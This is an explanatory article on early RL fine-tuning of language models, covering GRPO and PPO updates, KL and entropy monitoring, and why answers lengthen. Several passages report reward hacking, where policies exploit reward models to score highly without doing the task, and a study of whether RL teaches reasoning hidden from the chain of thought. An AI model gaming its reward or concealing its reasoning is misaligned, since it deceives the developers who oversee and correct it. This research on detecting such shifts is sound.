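# Behavioral shifts in the earliest steps of RL fine-tuning and how to monitor them

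## How an RL run changes a language model

In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine learning system makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Developers of large language models use it late in training, in a stage called RL fine-tuning. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and often to imitate example answers. In RL fine-tuning it writes its own answers, and the training program scores them and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Companies first used the method widely to make chat assistants more helpful. More recently, they have used it to train "reasoning" models, which work through math and coding problems at length before they answer.

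A model's behavior can change quickly at the start of an RL run. Within a few dozen rounds, its answers may become several times longer or shorter, one format may replace the others, or the model may stop trying alternatives. Developers want some of these changes, but others are side effects, and a few of those matter for safety.

### One step of training

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy and a complete answer drawn from it a rollout. Training changes only the probabilities, so if a model has become terser or more flattering, certain tokens have become more likely in certain contexts.

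*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the cycle that engineers call a step. The training program picks a batch of prompts. The policy writes several answers to each, and the program records the probability of every token the policy chose. A reward function scores each finished answer. The program converts these scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than expected. It then adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Finally, it copies the new weights to the software that generates text, and the next batch begins.

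Each batch of answers comes from a model that the previous batch has just changed, which matters when monitoring the first steps. Suppose answers that open with a plan score slightly above average in step 1. Slightly more of the answers in step 2 will then open with a plan, which gives training more examples of that opening to reinforce. Small advantages can compound in this way, even when they arise by chance.

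### Eight answers to one problem

Many recent runs compute advantages with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the answers earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model gives eight answers to one algebra problem, three of them correct, and a checker scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²)/8, which is about 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong answer has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The update makes the three correct answers more likely and the five wrong ones less likely. Rewards of +1 and −1 would produce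 the same advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

Rare successes get a stronger push. With one correct answer in eight, its advantage would be +2.65.

In the usual version, every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive line of algebra or to the bullet points around it. If two of the three correct answers and one of the five wrong ones used bullet points, the bullet points receive a net advantage of 2 × 1.29 − 0.77 = 1.81 (ignoring differences in length), even though they didn't help solve the problem. Over thousands of problems, most such coincidences cancel out, but a habit that tends to accompany answers the checker accepts, correct or not, continues to be reinforced.

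If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is common at the start of a run. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba's four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B gave eight answers per prompt, and 7.1% of its answers were correct when training began. Even if every problem had been equally hard, about 55% of the groups (0.929⁸) would have contained only wrong answers, and uneven difficulty raises that share. So the amount of usable signal in a step can vary a good deal within a run.

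### What PPO does differently

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO gets its expectation from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the remaining reward from any point in the text, so different tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. However, this adds a network that is typically about as large as the policy, and as Verma notes, errors in its predictions directly affect the advantages.

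GRPO kept PPO's other main component, the clip. For each token the program computes a ratio $r_t$, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer (this $r_t$ is not a reward), and maximizes

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Clipping with the common setting ε = 0.2 removes the incentive to raise a rewarded token above 1.2 times its earlier probability or to push a penalized one below 0.8 times. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

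The clip measures change only from the policy that generated the current batch, so small increases can compound across batches. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% in one round and 1.44% in the next, and would reach 38% after twenty such rounds. In a run that makes only one update per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did, the ratio is exactly 1 when the update is computed, so the clip has no effect.

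### Where the score comes from

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model, called the policy, to earn higher scores. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models of one to seven billion parameters this way to summarize Reddit posts. They subtracted a penalty of 0.05 times the policy's distance from its starting point from the reward model's score, to keep the policy from producing text that the reward model had not been trained to score.

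In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each output by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. Researchers at DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with two equally weighted rules of this kind, one rewarding a correct result and the other rewarding reasoning placed inside designated tags. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models through reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the intended task. To limit reward hacking on general requests, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage.

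Both kinds of score are proxies. Style influences a checker less than it does a reward model, but code that passes the tests may still fail to do what the user asked.

### What the dashboards measure

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. At one position $s$, meaning the prompt plus the text so far, it is

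$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens $a$. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's own probabilities are, with no reference to the past:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

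Entropy and KL divergence cannot substitute for each other. Suppose a model chooses between two openings, "Sure" and "First". If training moves their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats (using natural logarithms), and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. If training instead moves them from 90/10 to 10/90, the model's preferred opening switches and the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, but entropy is the same before and after.

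KL figures from different papers may not be comparable. Huang and colleagues sum the divergence over a whole answer, while other teams average it per token. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty didn't measure the model's total change over the run. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied GRPO recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. A team can still log KL divergence without penalizing it.

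*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewarding a token that was already likely lowers the policy's entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so rewarding correct answers mostly lowers entropy. In the extreme case, called entropy collapse, the model stops exploring while the reward could still improve.

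Mean length is the average number of tokens per rollout. A rapid fall that removes useful reasoning is called length collapse. Growth is harder to interpret because most runs cut answers off at a maximum length, and the mean then understates how long they would have been.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a given step. The weights are enough to test the model later, but resuming training exactly where it left off also requires the state of the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. The run in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) stopped after 28 updates, then continued to 35 with that state intact. Teams often save checkpoints infrequently. The runs in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) lasted up to 2,000 steps and were saved every 20, so the logs are the only record of what happened in steps 1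 to 19.

### Why step 20 means different things

Step counts from different runs are usually not comparable, because papers define a step differently. R1-Zero and the *DAPO* model were trained on almost the same schedule, in which each round sampled 8,192 answers, split them into 16 portions, and made one weight update per portion. DeepSeek counts each update as a step, whereas *DAPO* gives its warm-up in sampling rounds and plots its headline result in updates. All the answers used in R1-Zero's first 16 steps therefore came from the starting model, so its training rollouts could not show any change in behavior before step 17, however much the weights had changed.

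Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus in very small steps (*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, 2025). Each step used as many answers as a step of R1-Zero's training, but the learning rate, which scales each weight change, was one sixtieth as large.

| Run | What counts as a step | Answers per step | Answers by step 20 | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | one weight update | 512 | 10,240 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
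| Qwen2.5-32B, *DAPO* | one sampling round, 16 updates | 8,192 | 163,840 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, reached at step 20 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | one batch of 64 prompts | 512 | 10,240 | 5 × 10⁻⁸, reached at step 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | one batch of 128 prompts | 1,024 | 20,480 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3.5-9B, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | one batch of 384 prompts | 3,072 | 61,440 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, reached at step 5 |

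The sum of the learning rates over all updates is a rough measure of how far the weights can have moved, because with Adam-family optimizers the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate. By step 20 the sum is roughly 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the *DAPO* run and at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

The number of updates per batch also changes the shape of the curve. In *RLEP* (2025), the model improved faster at first with 16 small updates per sampling round than with 8 larger ones, but the run with 8 ended at higher accuracy. Group size (the number of answers sampled per prompt) and learning rate affect how noisy the early curve is. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained more steadily with a group size of eight than with two. In the same paper, a higher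 learning rate led to larger fluctuations but also higher accuracy.

"Early" therefore has to be defined separately for each run. It can mean the first tens of steps of a named setup, or the steps before reward growth slows. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) reports a change of regime in Qwen3-0.6B near step 20, when responses stopped lengthening rapidly but accuracy kept rising. The Qwen3-4B run in the table reached 41% training accuracy by step 50 and leveled off at 50 to 54% after about step 150, so its early phase is longer. The Qwen3.5-9B run had only 35 steps, so step 20 was past its halfway point.

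### Training health and alignment

Entropy, length, KL divergence and the share of unanimous groups describe training health, meaning whether the run is stable and the model still has something to learn from. Alignment is whether the model pursues what its designers and users want. The changes relevant to alignment are reward hacking, sycophancy (telling people what they would like to hear), deception, and a written chain of thought that no longer shows how the model reached its answer. Poor training health may or may not be a sign of any of these changes.

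A health metric such as KL divergence can sometimes indicate that a policy is gaming the reward model. Two of the one-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, on summaries of at most 53 tokens. Both earned higher reward than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had started running words together without spaces.

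Training metrics can also look good when a run is failing and bad when it is working. Verma mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, with a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and the order to stop the run had already been written. But the run was fine, because those steps consisted of groups in which every answer was wrong, and the model was learning from the other steps. These are one practitioner's accounts of his own runs, though the zero loss in the second follows directly from the GRPO formula.

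Detecting whether a model's reasoning has become less visible takes a separate test, because accuracy can rise whether or not the model shows its work. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a run that trained Qwen3-235B for 114 steps on four-digit multiplication. The model was free to write filler such as counting, which might give it room to compute without visible reasoning. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 66.5% during training. Afterwards, accuracy was 73.6% when the answer was prefilled with random numbers and 73.2% when it was not, a difference within noise, so this run had not given the model a lasting hidden skill. The run covers one narrow task, and a different reward might give a different result.

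The timing of alignment-relevant changes also varies. Reward hacking starts at such different steps under different training recipes that *SimHack* (2026) presents a simulator, fitted on earlier runs, to forecast when it will start under recipes that haven't been run yet.

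## How much of the change comes at the start

Monitoring the first steps of a run most closely makes sense only if most of the change happens in those steps. This could mean that accuracy and answer length change fastest at the start, that the weights do, or that reward rises fastest relative to how far the policy has moved. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

### Accuracy and answer length

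Accuracy is the clearest example of early change. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B's training accuracy rose from 7% to a plateau of 50 to 54%, with 73 to 80% of that gain made by step 50. The team kept the checkpoint from step 460, so most of the gain came in about the first ninth of the steps leading to it.

The median response length also grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens, and the share of responses with no valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%. The paper gives only start and end values for these two measures, so they may have changed more gradually than accuracy did.

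An answer without a result counts as wrong, so some of the accuracy gain could come from finishing more answers. By a rough calculation, this part is small. At the first step, about 12% of the answers that contained a result were correct (0.071/0.592). If the model had learned only to finish, at the same success rate, accuracy would have risen from 7.1% to just under 12%. The remaining 40 points or so came from a higher success rate among finished answers.

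A model may keep changing after its training accuracy levels off. The team chose the checkpoint at step 460, about 300 steps into the plateau, because it had the best accuracy on held-out problems. With the same recipe, the best checkpoint came at step 320 for Qwen3-8B and step 500 for Llama-3.2-3B. Because the scores are noisy, a late checkpoint will sometimes score highest by luck, but all three chosen checkpoints were late.

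Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus stopped improving much sooner. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, 90 RL steps on about 6,000 problems raised its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, by more than 10%, and further steps didn't improve it. Before that, the model had already trained on more than 1.4 million worked examples, so it had less to learn than Qwen3-4B. Training also cut answers off at about 31,000 tokens, which limited the gain from longer reasoning.

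The figure of 90 steps is uncertain because Microsoft picked the checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024. According to the same report, AIME averages over five attempts can differ by 5 to 10 percentage points between repeats. During this run, the AIME score correlated strongly with answer length but only weakly with the reward, so a team monitoring only the reward would have struggled to tell when the improvement happened.

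### Why the gains slow down

Part of the slowdown follows from how RL updates work. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the expected change in a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For one choice among several tokens, with learning rate $\eta$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta z_v)=\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big]$$

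where $\pi(v)$ is the token's probability and $A(v)$ its advantage. When advantages average zero over the policy, the bracket reduces to $A(v)$. The push on a token is then its probability times its advantage, so rare tokens barely move, however good they are.

Suppose a model has three ways to begin a solution. It uses its usual method 50% of the time, with 60% success, a poor method 49% of the time, with 20% success, and a rare method 1% of the time, with 90% success. The average success rate is 40.7%. The push each method gets is its probability times the difference between its success rate and the average, leaving out the learning rate and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which scale every push equally. The usual method gets 0.50 × 0.193 = 0.097 and the rare one gets 0.01 × 0.493 = 0.005, so the usual method gains about 20 times faster even though the rare one succeeds more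 often.

If the usual method has risen to 98% of answers and the poor one has fallen to 1%, average success is 59.9%, so the usual method has almost no advantage left. Its push is 0.001, against 0.003 for the rare method. In practice, the rare method may take a long time to benefit, because 92% of eight-answer groups would not contain it.

Yao and colleagues call these two stages exploitation and exploration. Their analysis leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and the main derivation covers a single token. Still, the analysis would explain a fast rise followed by a slow one, and it suggests that early and late training may change different behaviors. Early training mostly strengthens what the model already does often, while a behavior the starting model almost never shows may spread only after the accuracy curve has flattened.

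### How far the weights travel

The weights give a less clear picture. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tracked two eight-billion-parameter models from step 20 to step 960: IBM's Granite-3.3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. Each step used 1,024 answers. For each weight matrix they measured the distance from the start of RL relative to the matrix's original size:

$$\delta(W_t)=\frac{\lVert W_t-W_0\rVert_2}{\lVert W_0\rVert_2}$$

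Most of the final distance accumulated within the first 200 to 400 steps. In Nemotron-H's attention layers, the distance reached 80% of its final value by step 400, whereas it would have reached 42% if it had grown evenly.

The learning rate probably accounts for a good part of that difference, because it fell linearly over 1,000 steps. If it fell to zero, weights moving steadily in one direction would have covered 64% of their final distance by step 400, and weights moving at random would have covered 89%, because a random walk gets away from its starting point more and more slowly. The measured 80% lies between the two. The run also had a KL penalty, which may have limited later movement.

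Runwal and colleagues also counted the parameters that had changed by more than 1% of their starting value. The share was about 1.5% at step 20 and 5 to 6% at step 960, so it reached at least a quarter of its final level in the first 2% of the steps. Small weights need only a small change to cross the threshold, so this count exaggerates how much of the network had changed in any important way.

Distance in the weights is also a poor guide to behavior. The same experiment compared RL runs from two versions of each model, one with an extra stage of training on mathematics, code and science text. The distance curves were nearly identical, and the final distances differed by less than 20%, but Granite-3.3 scored about 37 points lower in mathematics when RL started from the version without the extra stage. Like the distance, benchmark scores rose fastest early on, but many were still rising late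 in training, including Granite-3.3's scores on two coding benchmarks.

### Nearly straight paths

In *Not All Steps are Informative*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 12 RL setups, covering seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms. They fitted straight lines to the values of individual weights against the step number, excluding weights that never changed. They measured the quality of each fit by $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. The median $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every setup, and 70 to 82% of the fits exceeded 0.7.

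If weights move in straight lines at constant speed, no part of training is special. But an $R^2$ of 0.8 is compatible with a good deal of bending. Take a weight whose distance from its starting value follows

$$1-e^{-t/250}$$

where $t$ is the step number. By step 400 it has covered 82% of the distance it will cover by step 960, about what Runwal and colleagues found. A straight line fitted to the same curve from step 0 to 960 still has an $R^2$ of 0.82, in the middle of the range that Wang and colleagues report. At the start, this weight moves almost four times as fast as its average over the run. In the first 20 steps it covers 8% of the distance, where a straight path would cover 2%.

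So both results can be right, and neither rules out a burst of change in the first tens of steps. Wang and colleagues also used a constant learning rate and no KL penalty, so neither a decaying learning rate nor a penalty slowed the change in the weights. They do not give the range of steps behind each regression, but their other experiments use up to 1,200 training steps. If the regressions cover that many steps, the first 20 have little influence on the fit.

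A random walk is also a better baseline than zero for these $R^2$ values. Nelson and Kang (1984) showed in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a random walk with no trend has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44 when regressed on time. The RL medians are well above that, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with zero suggests.

Predicting later training from early steps is a harder test, because a random walk cannot be extrapolated. Wang and colleagues drew a line between a 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights at steps 0 and 300, then extended it without further training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving until about step 900 on the extended line, then fell. In another test, they alternated 20 real RL steps with 100 extrapolated ones. After 180 real steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 exceeded 38%, a level that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach.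 The direction of the early updates therefore already contained much of what the longer run would learn.

### What fixes the direction

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the direction to settle early. While the model remains close to its starting point, the GRPO gradient is approximately

$$g(\theta)\approx\frac{\bar p_\theta}{\sigma_\theta}\,v_R$$

Here $\bar p_\theta$ is the current success rate, $\sigma_\theta=\sqrt{\bar p_\theta(1-\bar p_\theta)}$ is the standard deviation of a reward of 0 or 1, and $v_R$ is the direction in weight space that makes the starting model's correct answers more likely, averaged over those answers. The fraction in front changes as the model improves, but $v_R$ does not. On this account, RL keeps strengthening the correct answers that the model could already produce at the start of training.

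The optimizer doesn't seem to be the cause, since replacing AdamW, the usual choice, with plain gradient descent left the median $R^2$ at 0.81. Noise in the training signal may contribute. When the researchers added random noise to ordinary training on example answers, the median rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, perhaps because noise hides the finer adjustments and leaves only the main trend.

The theory conflicts somewhat with the two-stage account, in which a rare but better method eventually overtakes the usual one, and the experiments can't resolve the conflict. To test whether behavior also changes linearly, Wang and colleagues had the starting model answer AIME problems, then measured how the probability of each token in those answers changed during training. The median $R^2$ was again 0.73 or higher, and the largest changes, in connecting words such as "wait" and "but", tended to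 be the most linear. But because the starting model wrote all the answers, a habit it almost never showed would hardly appear in them, even if that habit became common by step 500.

The line doesn't describe the start of a run especially well either. For extrapolation, the paper recommends taking the first checkpoint 20 to 30% of the way through the available steps to avoid an unstable initial phase, although the exact choice mattered little. The weights also stopped following straight lines near entropy collapse. Wang and colleagues could not tell which came first, so a loss of linearity may be a warning sign or only a consequence of the collapse.

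### Reward per unit of KL

Research on RLHF gives another reason to expect large early gains relative to KL divergence from the starting policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence. Since the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, the first quarter of the divergence accounts for about half of the gain.

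A small example shows where the square root comes from. A model is equally likely to open with "Sure" or "First", and "First" gets one more point of reward. Raising the probability of "First" to 60% increases the average reward by 0.1 and moves the model 0.020 nats of KL from its starting point. Raising it to 70% increases the average reward by 0.2, with a KL of 0.082 nats. Doubling the gain takes about four times the KL because KL is at its minimum at the starting point and grows with the square of a small change.

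In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that if extreme rewards are sufficiently rare under the starting policy, the average reward cannot rise by more than a constant times the square root of the KL divergence from that policy.

The reward in these results is the score that training optimizes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, asked what happens to true quality. Because human judgments are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold reward under RL followed

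$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, even while the proxy score keeps improving. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. At a quarter of the KL needed to reach the peak, where $d=d^*/2$, the formula gives (1 + ln 2)/2, or 85%, of the maximum gain. At about 7.4 times the peak's KL, the whole gain is gone. The formula is least reliable at the very beginning, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

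Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later tested the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They found that quality similarly rose and then fell as KL grew. The decline often began before the first pass through the training data ended.

The relationship between reward and KL doesn't determine how reward changes with steps, because KL can grow at any rate during a run. The first quarter of the KL brings half of the proxy gain, so if KL grows evenly with the step number, half of the gain comes in the first quarter of the steps. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, however, KL grew roughly with the square of the step number. The first quarter of the KL then takes about half of the steps, so the proxy reward rises in a roughly straight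 line, with no early surge.

Linear dynamics lead to the same prediction. If token probabilities shift at a steady rate, KL at first grows with the square of the step number, so the square-root law predicts a steady rise in reward. Qwen3-4B's accuracy did not rise steadily. The law may not carry over from reward-model scores to accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether their linear dynamics hold in RLHF.

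The claim that RL changes models most in the first tens of steps therefore rests mainly on accuracy curves such as Qwen3-4B's. For the weights, the early period is the first few hundred steps, and the direction of change settles sooner than its size. For KL, it is the first part of a total that one run may reach in 20 steps and another in 500, so an alarm set at a KL value and one set at a step number will go off at different times.

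## Why a small Qwen model's answers grew fourfold in forty steps

An accuracy curve shows when a model changes, but not why its answers get longer instead of shorter. Lin and colleagues at Huawei studied this in Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with about 600 million parameters. They used answers the model wrote before any RL to calculate whether its later answers would get longer or shorter. They then measured how much of the later improvement came from habits the model already had.

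The team trained the model with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. Qwen3 can write a long chain of thought before it answers, but the prompt inserted an empty thinking block, so the model began its answer as if it had already finished thinking. The team used no KL penalty or clipping and repeated the training with three random seeds.

Answers averaged about 585 tokens at the start, 858 to 1,044 at step 10, and 2,395 to 2,964 at step 40, depending on the seed. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 44.0% to an average of 70.4% over the same forty steps.

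The growth looks odd because, before training, the model's longer answers to the same problem were slightly less likely to be correct than its shorter ones. Anyone who checked that correlation would have expected training to shorten the answers.

### Which weight changes matter most

A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect on its answers or almost none, depending on which weights change and in what proportions. Each such combination of changes is a direction in weight space. The Fisher information matrix records how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction:

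$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[G\,G^{\top}\big],\qquad G=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer the model wrote to it, and $G$ lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of that answer. Calculating $F$ requires no rewards or correct answers. If the weights move a small distance $\varepsilon$ in direction $v$, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is about $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,v^\top F v$. A direction is steep if $v^\top F v$ is large, meaning that a small step along it changes the outputs a lot.

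In Qwen3-0.6B, the steepest direction was 10 to 100 times as sensitive as most of the others. About one parameter in 100,000, or some 6,000 weights, accounted for half of its squared length. Moving along this direction makes words such as "wait" and "but" more likely, and the boxed final answer and the end-of-text token less likely. When Lin and colleagues estimated the steepest directions separately from two halves of their problems, the effects on token probabilities were nearly identical, so these directions reflect general habits rather than the details of particular problems.

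Sensitivity before RL also helps identify the individual weights that RL will use. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by sensitivity before training the model on mathematics. The most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of those with the largest 1% of gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights produced 85% of the improvement from training all of them.

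### The selection–response relation

Lin and colleagues combine sensitivity with reward in a formula they compare to one from quantitative genetics, which predicts how a trait responds to selective breeding. For a behavior $z$, such as the logarithm of answer length, the initial rate of change under ideal gradient training is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{d\tau}=\sum_k \mu_k\,z_k\,r_k$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $\mu_k$ is the sensitivity of direction $k$. The other two factors measure how closely the behavior ($z_k$) and the reward ($r_k$) go together with that direction. The ordinary covariance between length and reward is the same sum without $\mu_k$, plus a term for variation that no small weight change can affect. The covariance and the response to training can therefore have opposite signs.

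Suppose one weight controls whether an answer includes a check of the result, and another controls whether the answer repeats itself. At the start, each happens in half of all answers, independently of the other.

| Kind of answer | Length in tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 50% |
| Check only | 500 | 60% |
| Repetition only | 700 | 30% |
| Both | 800 | 40% |

Longer answers do worse on average: the two longer kinds are correct 35% of the time and the two shorter kinds 55%. Relative to the average, including a check adds 50 tokens and raises accuracy by 5 points, while repetition adds 150 tokens and lowers accuracy by 10 points. Leaving out either one has the opposite effect, by the same amounts. The covariance between length and accuracy is therefore 50 × 0.05 − 150 × 0.10 = −12.5.

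Now suppose the same small change to a weight shifts the log-odds of its behavior about seven times as far for checking as for repetition. This factor counts twice, because the reward gradient on the checking weight is seven times larger for the same effect on accuracy, and each unit of movement in that weight then changes behavior seven times as much. The sensitivities are therefore about 50 for checking and 1 for repetition, and the response is 50 × 2.5 − 1 × 15 = +110. An update that raises the share of answers with a check from 50% to 60% lowers the share with repetition only from 50% to 49.6%. Average length rises by about 9 tokens, even though longer answers scored worse.

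Real optimizers weaken this effect. AdamW, which Lin and colleagues used, rescales updates so that weights with large and small gradients move by more similar amounts, reducing the first of the two factors of seven. In the example, length would still grow if both weights moved equally, because 7 × 50 is more than 150. In the real run, the opposing effects on length were more closely balanced. When the team replayed the first update on four batches of 512 answers, its calculated net effect was to make answers very slightly shorter. Over later steps, the updates along the steep directions added up, while the other effects on length had no consistent direction. The formula therefore gave the right sign over the first ten steps but not for the first step alone.

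### The same model under a 32-token limit

The team applied the formula to Qwen3-0.6B in three settings, using only the starting checkpoint.

| Setting | Covariance of length and reward | Forecast | Observed mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, thinking suppressed | negative | longer | 585 to 964 tokens by step 10 |
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | negative | longer | 3.2 times the starting length |
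| MATH, direct answer in at most 32 tokens | negative | shorter | 28.8 to 8.0 tokens by step 5 |

The covariance alone would have predicted the correct sign only in the third setting. Still, random guessing would get all three signs right one time in eight, and the forecasts don't include how much length would change or when it would stop changing.

In the direct-answer setting, the prompt asked for the result immediately. The untrained model often began to explain anyway, and the 32-token limit cut off 77% of its answers. Only 24% contained a boxed result, and 3.6% were correct. Changing the prompt and limit also reversed which direction was more sensitive. The direction that controls the length of reasoning was 8 times as sensitive as the one that controls answer format when the limit was 8,192 tokens, but the format direction was 60 times as sensitive when the limit was 32.

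After 60 steps, answers averaged about 8 tokens, nearly all had a boxed result, and accuracy was 13.8%. Much of this gain came from the format, since the untrained model reached 8.1% when the team started the box for it. The 72% drop in length by step 5 was therefore an improvement, unlike the length collapse that a faulty value model can cause in PPO.

### How much the model could already do

If RL mainly releases an existing habit, a change to the weights made without RL should be able to release it too. Lin and colleagues shifted the starting weights once along the steepest direction, which raised held-out accuracy by 13.77 points and made answers 4.2 times as long. Random shifts of the same size changed accuracy by only about a point. They got the direction from unlabeled answers, but based the size of the shift on how far one of their RL runs had moved along that direction by step 40.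 With twice the shift, 60% of answers hit the 8,192-token limit and accuracy on the development problems fell to 36.7%, below the untrained model's 45.5%.

Making answers longer did not by itself improve accuracy. When the team lowered the probability of the token that ends an answer, mean length rose to as much as 3,680 tokens, but accuracy stayed at about 45%. Most of the added text came after the first boxed answer, and in the most extreme version the model boxed a result almost 12 times per response. The weight shift, by contrast, doubled the amount of text before the first boxed answer.

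The researchers next split the weight change from forty steps of RL into movement along the six steepest directions and everything else, then applied each part separately to the starting model.

| Change to the starting model | Held-out accuracy | Gain in points | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | | 577–586 |
| Six steepest directions only | 59.7% | 15.7 | 2,347–3,626 |
| Remainder only | 51.5% | 7.5 | 699–970 |
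| Both parts | 69.7% | 25.7 | 2,397–3,032 |
| Full RL, 40 steps | 70.4% | 26.4 | 2,395–2,964 |

The six directions account for about 60% of the accuracy gain and nearly all of the growth in length. The remainder is more than noise that happens to help, because when the team replaced it with a version trained on shuffled rewards, accuracy was 4.7 to 7.2 points lower than with the six directions alone.

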